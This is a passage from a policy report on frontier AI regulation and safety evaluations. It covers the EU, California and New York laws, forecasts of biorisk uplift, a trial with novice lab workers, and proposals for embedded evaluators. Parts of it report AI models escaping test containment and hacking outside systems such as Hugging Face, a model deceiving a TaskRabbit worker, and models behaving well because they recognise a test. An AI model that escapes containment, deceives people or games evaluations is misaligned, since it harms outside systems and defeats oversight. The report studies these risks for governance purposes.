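The regime they proposed had three building blocks. First, governments would support developers, academics, ethics and safety experts and consumer representatives in writing safety standards, which could later become law. Second, regulators would learn what developers were doing through registration, mandatory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Third, there would be ways to make companies comply. Voluntary certification was a start, but the authors expected it to be insufficient. A supervisory authority could publicly name offenders, fine them or bar them from the market.

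Licensing was the strictest option. Under a deployment licence, as with drug approval, a developer could not release a model widely until it had shown that the model met the standards. A development licence would be required before training, because a model can be stolen before its release and companies often use new models internally first. The United States already requires this kind of early permission for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where milder measures seemed inadequate, and said it could be excessive for the models of 2023.

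They suggested four minimum safety standards:

- Assess the risks thoroughly, including tests for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably a model does what its user or developer intends.
- Bring in outside experts to examine the model, with enough access, time and money to do it properly.
- Follow set rules that link the assessed risk to how, and whether, to release the model.
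- Keep watching for new information after release, repeat a short assessment perhaps every three months, and tighten the safeguards if the risk has grown.

Under the release rules, a chatbot that answers primary-school biology questions would need no special restrictions. An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them would need strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users. If an assistant could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture by itself, the developer should not release it and should consider deleting it.

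Frontier developers might also need to avoid large jumps in capability between successive models, secure their models against theft, and predict a model's abilities from small-scale experiments before training it.

### Jeremy Howard's reply

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, gave feedback on the paper, for which the authors thanked him. He then turned his review into a public attack, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He argued that no developer can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose model, just as no manufacturer can make a computer that nobody can misuse. The only way to prevent misuse, he wrote, is to deny people access to the model itself and offer them a restricted service. He warned that employees of a few licensed companies would then have far more power than everyone else and could use it to build still better models. A licensing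 board would decide who joined them, which he thought might make it the most powerful body in the world.

Howard also thought control would fail. Anyone who steals a model can copy it for free, and volunteers could pool their gaming computers to train a new one. Stopping them would require monitoring ordinary people's computers. He preferred to regulate risky applications, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect vulnerable equipment such as DNA printers. He argued that open models would let many more people find and counter threats.

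Howard argued that existing liability laws are enough if AI never becomes overwhelmingly powerful, and that concentrating it in a few companies would be disastrous if it does. His argument leaves out the case that most concerned Anderljung and colleagues, in which a model might help a small group make a weapon without being powerful enough to let its owner dominate society. The spread of such a model would be more dangerous than its concentration in a few companies.

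Howard's point about open models is stronger. The paper called open release an important public good, but proposed that developers hold back dangerous capabilities until they could show that deployment was safe. Howard replied that an open model can never meet such a test, because anyone can retrain it. Applied strictly, the standard would in effect ban open frontier models. The paper offered only a partial answer, that smaller and less capable models could stay open. Chinese open-weight models now trail the best closed American ones by months, which also supports Howard's doubts about stopping the spread of capable models.

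Recent events give less support to Howard's claim that developing a model cannot be harmful because models do harm only when someone uses them. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) reports dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. Howard could reply that testing a model is a kind of use, but rules on how hospitals or banks use AI would not have applied to those tests. The incidents therefore support the 2023 paper's view that regulation should begin before release.

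### Present harms and the paper's own doubts

Critics also objected that speculative dangers draw attention away from real ones. Howard quoted Aidan Gomez, a co-inventor of the design behind modern language models, who called it "an absurd use of our time" to spend all of it debating extinction. Other critics said the focus on extinction put pressure on researchers who study current harms.

Anderljung and colleagues had written that governments should address the risks of existing systems urgently, and that frontier regulation should be one part of a wider policy. This only partly answers the objection, because legislators have limited time even if a good policy has room for both. California has passed laws on companion chatbots, deepfakes, privacy and workers as well as its frontier law, which is some evidence against crowding out, at least in law-making. Howard had also argued that there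 was time to wait, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 at less than 1 per cent. In November 2026, however, California's government was asking for the power to limit AI that designs its own successors.

The paper conceded many of the other objections in advance. It warned that licensing could centralise power, that governments could abuse new powers, that companies might capture the regulator or move abroad, and that compliance costs could slow useful innovation. It had no satisfactory legal definition of frontier AI and left open which agency should be in charge. It also assumed that frontier models would stay expensive. If millions of people could build one, the paper said, it might be better to regulate use and strengthen society's defences, which is close to Howard's position.

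Howard was only partly right that the paper failed to address the gap in power between companies and everyone else. It identified the danger but only briefly suggested remedies, which were action against abuses of market dominance and government support for wide access to low-risk systems.

### Three later refinements

Anderljung and colleagues had left open how detailed the legal duties should be. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), another GovAI paper, compared two ways of writing them. A principle might require a model to be safe, while a rule would specify which test the developer must run. Rules are easier to enforce and give companies more certainty, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommended starting with principles under close oversight and making them more specific as knowledge improves. This works only if the regulator has enough expertise to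 judge what companies do, since otherwise principles are little better than self-regulation.

In 2025 Sophie Williams, Jonas Schuett and Anderljung wrote about downstream developers, who modify models that other companies have built. A downstream developer can add dangerous abilities or remove safeguards, which undermines any rules on the original developer. But there are many of these companies, and regulating them all would be costly and could stifle useful work. Williams and her co-authors expected that the original developers would have to limit the risks of later changes to their models, and thought direct duties on downstream companies might be justified where those companies could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

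The laws place few duties on downstream companies. In New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, which is far more than it takes to remove a model's safeguards.

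Peter Wills argued in 2025 that governments should supervise frontier developers as they supervise banks. Bank supervisors read internal records, question managers and press for changes, often in private, even when no one has broken a rule. They use their judgement where the written rules don't cover a case. An AI supervisor with similar powers could examine models that a company uses internally but has not released.

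Supervision can fail even when the supervisor has good information. American supervisors found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023 but did not get them fixed in time. New York has come closest to the supervisory model in one respect, because it put its new AI office inside the department that supervises the state's banks. But the office's work centres on disclosure, and its powers are much narrower than a bank supervisor's.

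### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

California took longer to settle on an approach. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar et al., 2025) outlined the "trust but verify" approach that SB 53 then adopted. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the law as a pared-down successor to the vetoed bill.

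Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and an amendment followed in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the amendment replaced much of the Act's text with language from SB 53, including the definition of a covered model. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

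The table compares the 2023 proposal with the three laws. The EU column gives the duties for models with systemic risk.

| | 2023 proposal | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standards | Experts, industry and civil society, with government support | Official standards bodies, with a code of practice in the meantime | Each large developer, in a published framework | As in California |
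| Notice to government | Registration and reports | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold | Large developers send summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers file a disclosure statement |
| Risk assessment | Required, with tests for dangerous capabilities | Required, with adversarial testing | Large developers explain whether and how they do it | As in California |
| Outside scrutiny | Required | Optional under the Act, but the Commission can test models | Large developers disclose any use of outside evaluators | As in California |
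| Release | Depends on assessed risk | Developers must reduce systemic risks; the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Large developers must follow their own framework | As in California |
| Reporting serious incidents | Required above a certain severity | Without undue delay | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Penalties | Fines or exclusion from the market | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
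| Licence | Possible for the highest risks | None | None | None |

Of the three laws, the EU Act is closest to the 2023 proposal because it requires developers to test their models and lets a public authority act on the results. The American laws mainly enact the proposal's reporting requirements. SB 53 prescribes no particular safety standards, according to the California State Assembly. It requires developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

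AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a developer with a vague framework has little to comply with. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its attorney general. Winshell reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments also narrowed the group of employees the law protects as whistleblowers.

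### SB 53 after a year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but it did not cover an important incident in its first year, when OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The state said the hack did not meet the threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary, developers must report a loss of control only if it causes injury or major property damage. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, said Newsom should have accepted the original one.

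In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 and similar laws into practice. Kevin Wei and Sophie Williams of GovAI were among its 13 authors. *Trust but Verify* describes a dilemma in which governments that act early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait leave people exposed. SB 53 deals with this by generating evidence. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims.

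The authors call the law a critical first step but say more should follow. Dangers that were hypothetical when it passed have since become documented problems. They want California to improve its capacity to evaluate models, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They think early decisions, such as how detailed the companies' frameworks must be and which incident reports to deal with first, will shape how the state manages risks for years.

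This is a sympathetic assessment. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California Report, and its co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped to lead that report. Even so, the improvements it proposes match the gaps that critics had found. Another co-author, Michael Chen, now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

Eight days later Newsom's administration released recommendations that go much further. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could order an emergency shutdown and cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors. If adopted, these measures would bring California closer to the 2023 proposal than any of the laws in the table. For now, developers are not required to have an audit. Another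 California law, SB 813, creates a tier of government-approved auditors, but using them is voluntary (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

Some developers now want more regulation too. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53's safeguards, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of five companies and found that they differed widely on control over releases. Anthropic wants an agency that can block a dangerous model. Google wants developers to certify their own models to an industry-funded body supervised by the government, and Meta rejects any review before release.

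### Did the paper influence the laws?

The most specific resemblance between the 2023 paper and the American rules is the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which the paper gave as an example before any of the rules used it. But the figure came from outside estimates of how much training compute would exceed that of any model up to then, and officials could have taken it from such estimates themselves.

Requirements to assess risks, report accidents and protect whistleblowers are even weaker evidence, because they are common in other regulated industries. The idea of licensing wasn't unique to GovAI either. The paper quoted the head of the RAND Corporation, a large American research institute, supporting it, and Microsoft proposed licences for powerful models in 2023.

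The paper probably did not play a large role in the EU's decision to regulate foundation models, because the European Parliament had already added rules for them to its version of the AI Act before the paper came out. Anderljung and colleagues cited that version. They might still have influenced the final negotiations.

The California Report is a documented source for the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), which names it in its findings. The report's connection to GovAI is weak. Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, gave feedback on the 2023 paper, which shows that he knew its argument but not that he used it. New York then borrowed California's text, so the RAISE Act's similarity to the 2023 proposal is not separate evidence of the proposal's influence.

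Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the 2023 paper, was one of four outside experts who advised on California's latest recommendations. But she had argued for years that governments should license private bodies to regulate AI, an idea closer to California's approved auditors than anything in the paper. Her advice may have reflected her own ideas rather than GovAI's.

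## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

Under the 2023 proposal, developers would have had to test new models for dangerous capabilities before releasing them. Two months earlier, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) had described what such tests should look for and what developers should do with the results. Ten of the 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, including Dafoe and the lead author, Toby Shevlane. Garfinkel and Anderljung were at GovAI, two others were at OpenAI and one was at Anthropic. The rest came from universities in Britain and Canada, two policy organisations, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit.

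### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The paper is about harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable damage to the political order. A model can cause such harm only if it has the ability and either a person misuses it or it acts harmfully by itself. Shevlane and colleagues therefore distinguished dangerous capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do when someone tries to get the most out of it, from alignment evaluations, which measure what it tends to do. For example, a tester could tell a model to break into a practice server to see whether it can, or give it an ordinary programming job to see whether it breaks into a server without being asked.

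"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities: cyberattack, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. A model with situational awareness can tell whether it is in training, under test or in real use. A model capable of self-proliferation could break out of the system it runs on, earn money, rent computers and run other AI systems on them. The list was not meant to be complete, and the paper suggests that the riskiest cases would combine several of these capabilities.

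They suggested a cautious rule that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if it has all the abilities needed to cause an extreme harm, on the assumption that someone will misuse it or that it will misbehave. This rule relies mostly on capability tests, which are easier than tests of how a model will behave, because one success shows that a model can do something, but no number of good answers proves that it will always behave well. For example, a chatbot may say it does not mind being shut down, but that is little evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it.

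### Using the results

Shevlane and colleagues wanted test results to affect decisions throughout a model's life. Before a large training run, the developer would test smaller models for early signs of danger, and would keep testing during the run. A sufficiently worrying result would be a reason to delay or pause training, change the training method, or settle for a weaker model. The developer would use later results to help decide whether to release the model, to whom and with what safeguards. It would widen access gradually and continue testing after release.

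Developers would also report worrying results to regulators and to one another, and publish enough for outside scientists to study the problem. A model with dangerous abilities would need strong security, including tight control over its network access and a quick way to cut it off.

The leading companies now routinely test models before release, and many publish the results. When the paper came out, ARC's evaluations team, which later became the non-profit METR, had already tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, and every framework METR studied in 2024 used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards.

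Testing by outside organisations has spread too. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, has assessed several models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has testing agreements with major American developers but no permanent legal standing, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*.

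The paper's more demanding ideas have made less progress. It suggested that an outside auditor or regulator might one day have to approve a risky training run. None of the EU, California or New York laws requires such approval. The paper also said that developers might need to test AI coding assistants before their own staff used them. METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from such internal use only in February and March 2026, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

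GovAI's share of the credit is hard to separate from everyone else's. Two of the 21 authors were from GovAI, and three of the developers that adopted the paper's ideas had staff who had helped to write it.

### From a test score to expected deaths

A capability test may show that a model can help someone make a virus, but a government also needs to know how much more likely an attack becomes and how many people it might kill. Luca Righetti, who started GovAI's threat modelling team, tried to estimate both in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, published in December 2025. He combined historical cases, expert judgement and reference-class forecasting, which estimates how often something will happen from how often similar things have happened.

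Righetti considered a scenario in which AI increases the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also enables them to plan a worrying attack. According to GovAI's summary, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and the chance over ten years from about 1.5 to 9.6 per cent. Righetti estimated that this would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage.

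These figures imply an average number of deaths per epidemic, *D*:

12,000 = (0.010 − 0.0015) × *D*

*D* ≈ 1.4 million

The 12,000 deaths are an average over many years without an epidemic, when nobody would die, and a few with a catastrophic one. The estimate is therefore very sensitive to the size of the epidemic, and halving *D* would halve the expected deaths. GovAI's summary adds that the damage would be higher if AI or other tools also helped discover new viruses, and that safeguards could reduce the risk significantly.

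The result depends just as heavily on how many capable people would attack. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 10 million STEM graduates, so AI gives the ability to another million. An increase of 0.85 percentage points then means each of the million has about a 1 in 120 million chance of causing an epidemic in a given year. If one attempt in ten succeeded, about one person in 12 million would have to try each year. Few people have ever attempted such an attack, so history is a poor guide to a rate this small. If the true rate were a tenth as high, there would be about a tenth as many extra deaths.

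Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the report. Their median estimates were similar to Righetti's, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain. This agreement is only weak evidence that the estimates are accurate, because reviewers who start from a finished model may stay close to its numbers.

### What other forecasters expected

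Earlier in 2025, GovAI and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, had asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters similar questions. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with at least 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about fixing problems in laboratory procedures.

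According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts put the risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. Oddly, this is lower than their figure for a high test score, even though the score is only indirect evidence that AI would help anyone make a virus. This may be because they expected a model with that score to help skilled scientists as well as novices.

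In the influenza scenario, the median risk fell back to 0.4 per cent if AI companies prevented users from getting around their safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The AI measures also required frontier models to have closed weights, which is hard to achieve when Chinese developers release open models. Even for closed models, the GovAI report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective.

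OpenAI's o3 matched the virologists in April 2025, years earlier than most participants had expected. Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the risk had already risen fivefold.

### A trial with novices

A laboratory trial that summer tested more directly whether AI helps people without training. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial. Righetti, by then at METR, was one of the paper's two senior authors.

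Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received objectives but no procedures, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus used in research.

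Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance, and with so few successes the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. The AI group did get further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, and it finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner. The team also pooled the tasks in an analysis it had not planned in advance. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

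The transcripts help explain why the benefit was small. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and chemicals. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial suggests that mid-2025 models did not produce the first effect in Righetti's scenario. For the three core tasks together, the pooled analysis gave an upper limit of 2.35 times the success rate without AI. That would raise the rate from 6.6 per cent to about 15.5 per cent, a gain of nine percentage points, compared with the ten Righetti assumed. The comparison is loose, because most participants had not yet graduated, nobody tested their ability to plan an attack, and a real attacker would have to find a laboratory but might have more than eight weeks. The models are also more than a year old, so the trial is a poor guide to what people could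 do with late-2026 models.

Experts had expected the models to help much more. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. The median prediction for the AI group was 27 per cent. Superforecasters predicted 16 per cent, which was too high but closer than the virologists' 40 per cent. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimate of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

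Parry and colleagues also asked what a more alarming trial would mean. The table compares the answer with the earlier estimates.

| Source | Event | Yearly risk before | Assumed change | Yearly risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti's model, summarised by GovAI | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker | 0.15% | 10 points more STEM graduates can make a complex pathogen, and AI helps them plan | 1.0% |
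| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | AI matches a top team on the VCT | 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 25% of novices with AI finish the core tasks, against 5% without | 0.7% |

Righetti's estimate of the risk rises almost sevenfold, while the risk in the last row only about doubles. These ratios exaggerate the disagreement, because the last two rows include laboratory accidents and attacks by groups, which depend less on what a lone novice can do. The increases in percentage points, 0.85 and 0.4, are much closer. Both are also small compared with the spread of individual estimates. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the estimates of outbreak risk ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a factor of 200.

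The number of expected deaths depends more on the size of the epidemic than on the choice between these forecasts. If every epidemic in the experts' forecast killed exactly 100,000 people, an increase of 1.2 percentage points would mean 1,200 more expected deaths a year. With Righetti's average of 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, the same increase would mean about 17,000 more.

### What developers report

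Outsiders can judge a test result only if the developer explains how it ran the test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological knowledge. The team, from GovAI, METR, SecureBio and Stanford, consulted 23 experts from government, AI companies and elsewhere.

STREAM is a checklist for model reports, the documents that developers publish alongside new models. Under STREAM, developers report a sample question, the exact version of the model tested, any active safeguards, and how human experts scored. They also say in advance what result would show that a model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and print that body's statement instead. A developer could satisfy the whole checklist with a bad test, because STREAM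 covers only the quality of reporting.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, which were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report included a sample question or a description of the evidence that would prove its conclusions wrong.

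The omissions could change how a reader judged a model:

- Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with older Gemini models but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest.
- OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59 per cent on the VCT, the same as its older model o1. It had used an easier format with one correct choice per question. When SecureBio required every correct choice, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35.
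- Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Without an example, readers could not tell whether it tested simple recall or the ability to plan.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so they show why a standard was needed but not whether STREAM has helped. The analysts had also helped write the checklist they used, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

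### Why a test can mislead

Even a well-reported test can give a false result. A low score may mean only that the testers did not find the right way to prompt the model. Researchers took many months, for example, to discover how much step-by-step prompting improved GPT-3.

A model that recognises a test may also behave well on purpose. Dafoe raised this possibility in his 2018 agenda, and Shevlane and colleagues discussed it under the name deceptive alignment. Such deception would most undermine alignment tests, which measure what a model does by choice, but a model could also hide an ability. Developers can make the problem worse by discarding models that fail, because over time this may favour training methods whose models only look safe. Shevlane and colleagues recommended keeping some tests private and examining a model's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

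In the summer of 2026 some models made the opposite mistake and treated real systems as part of a test. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a faulty set-up had given them internet access. In its September assessment, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The Hugging Face hack that summer also began during internal testing, when OpenAI's models got around limits on their internet access.

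Shevlane and colleagues had warned in 2023 that a test could itself do harm. They gave a mild example from ARC's evaluation of GPT-4, in which the model wrote deceptive messages to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. They added that a badly managed test of self-proliferation could end with a model actually spreading, and recommended isolating risky models and controlling their network access. The incidents of 2026 show that leading developers were still failing to do this reliably.

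The break-ins are stronger evidence of hacking ability than a benchmark score, because the systems were real. They show less about what the models would do in ordinary use, since the testers in Anthropic's cases had asked the models to attack something.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Most outside evaluators send a model questions over the internet and study its answers. They can't see how well the developer isolates a model under test, or who reads the alerts when one of the developer's own AI agents misbehaves. The GovAI-led paper *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposed that independent evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

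The idea had been tried twice. In March 2026 one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, and they had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

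Charnock and colleagues recommended replacing such visits with a permanent arrangement. Evaluators would examine how a developer monitors its own AI agents, what it prevents them from doing, and whether its models are aligned. They could ask for any further information, and the developer would have to give a reason for refusing. They would publish a detailed report at least every three months, from which the developer could remove sensitive details but not unfavourable findings. Serious concerns would go to the developer's board.

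An evaluator who can watch a model at work for months is more likely than one running ordinary tests to see how it behaves outside a recognisable test, and can check that a test is isolated before it begins. But the evaluator would also learn trade secrets, take up staff time and perhaps find evidence of wrongdoing, so developers have reasons to limit access. Charnock and colleagues suggested vetting evaluators, restricting what they take off the premises, and making them wait before joining a competitor.

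The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to host such evaluators when GovAI's paper appeared in September, so GovAI cannot take credit for the commitments. The paper was more useful in setting out the options for each part of the arrangement, since "employee-like access" could mean anything from a short visit with a one-line public statement to continuous scrutiny with full reports.

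The promises are still voluntary, and a developer could withdraw access after a critical report. Charnock and colleagues wanted the most serious unresolved concerns to reach a government body eventually. Illinois goes further by requiring large frontier developers to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit checks whether they comply with the state's requirements for their safety frameworks, so the auditor need not have the daily access that an embedded evaluator would have.

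## How frontier developers should manage risk

A test can show that a model is dangerous, but the company then has to decide what to do about it. In spring 2023, no frontier developer had published a framework for such decisions. GovAI asked experts what the companies should be doing, and its researchers have since worked out some of the answers in detail.

### The 2023 expert survey

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 people from AI companies, universities, think tanks and other non-profits to take a survey, and 51 responded. They rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). AGI labs are companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks.

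A majority of respondents supported 49 of the 50 practices, and the average agreement score was 1.39. The exception was telling other developers before releasing a powerful model. About 42 per cent agreed with that, 13 per cent disagreed, and the rest were neutral or did not know.

| Highest agreement | Score | Lowest agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | 1.9 | Notify other developers before release | 0.4 |
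| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | Avoid releasing models far more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
| Commission outside audits of models | 1.8 | Have developers scrutinise one another | 0.7 |
| Put safety restrictions on use | 1.8 | Notify affected parties before release | 0.9 |
| Have people attack the model to find weaknesses ("red teaming") | 1.8 | Notify a government body before release | 0.9 |

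Avoiding jumps in capability drew the most outright disagreement in the survey, at 16 per cent. *Frontier AI Regulation*, co-written by Anderljung, one of the survey's authors, still suggested it two months later.

About half the respondents worked for developers. GovAI's team had chosen people it considered leading experts, and acknowledged that its selection was probably biased towards people it knew. Company staff gave the practices the highest average score, 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in universities. But they were less supportive than others of two practices that would take some control away from their employers. They gave an average of 1.4 to pausing development after finding dangerous capabilities, compared with 1.9 among all other respondents, and 0.5 to notifying a government before release, compared with 1.5 among academics. With groups this small, neither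 difference was statistically significant.

Because the sample was so close to the developers, the survey helps show what well-informed people in the industry will accept in principle. It is not evidence that the practices work, or that a company would keep to them if doing so put it behind a rival. The statements were also abstract, so a respondent could strongly favour outside audits with anything in mind from a questionnaire to a six-month on-site review. Schuett and colleagues thought the wording had raised agreement, but they saw the survey as an early step. In their simple model, companies try out practices, the good ones spread, standards bodies write them down, and legislators make them law.

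### Three lines of defence

The survey also covered three arrangements common in banks: a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team. Respondents moderately supported all three, but Schuett and colleagues found no public sign that any leading developer had them.

Jonas Schuett had already adapted the banks' model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The first line is the staff who build and release models and are responsible for the risks they create. The second is a group of risk and compliance specialists who advise and challenge those staff. The third is internal auditors, who check the work of the other two and report to the board, so managers can't filter what the directors hear.

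Suppose a research team concludes that a new model can't help a novice make a virus. The risk specialists might ask whether the testers tried hard enough to get good answers from the model. Months later, the auditors might find that the specialists had only two days to review the tests, and report this to the board.

Schuett argued for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). Auditors can find weak practices that managers have missed, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. But they are employees, and they depend on the board to act on what they find. The second line can be weak too. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for dangerous models, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A committee of the board oversees their decisions.

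### How much risk is acceptable

Decision-makers need a standard for judging risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* pointed out that companies had defined their limits by what a model can do, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. A *risk threshold* would instead limit the likelihood and severity of the harm. For example, aviation regulators require catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to occur less than about once per billion flight hours.

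The GovAI paper "Risk thresholds for frontier AI" argued that nobody could estimate AI risks well enough to base a release decision directly on the estimate. It recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mainly on the capability thresholds. The OECD held a public consultation on risk thresholds in 2024.

Righetti's estimate for bioterrorism can illustrate the method. In his scenario, AI enables an extra 10 per cent of STEM graduates to make a complex pathogen, leading to 12,000 more expected deaths a year. If a company will accept at most 1,200, and deaths rise in proportion to the number of people who can make such a pathogen, it should set its capability threshold at an extra 1 per cent of STEM graduates.

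The difficulty is measuring an effect that small. In the trial with 153 novices, 6.6 per cent of those without AI completed the core tasks. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 7.6 per cent, using the usual standard of statistical significance, each group would need about

7.84 × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.076 × 0.924) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 10,300 people

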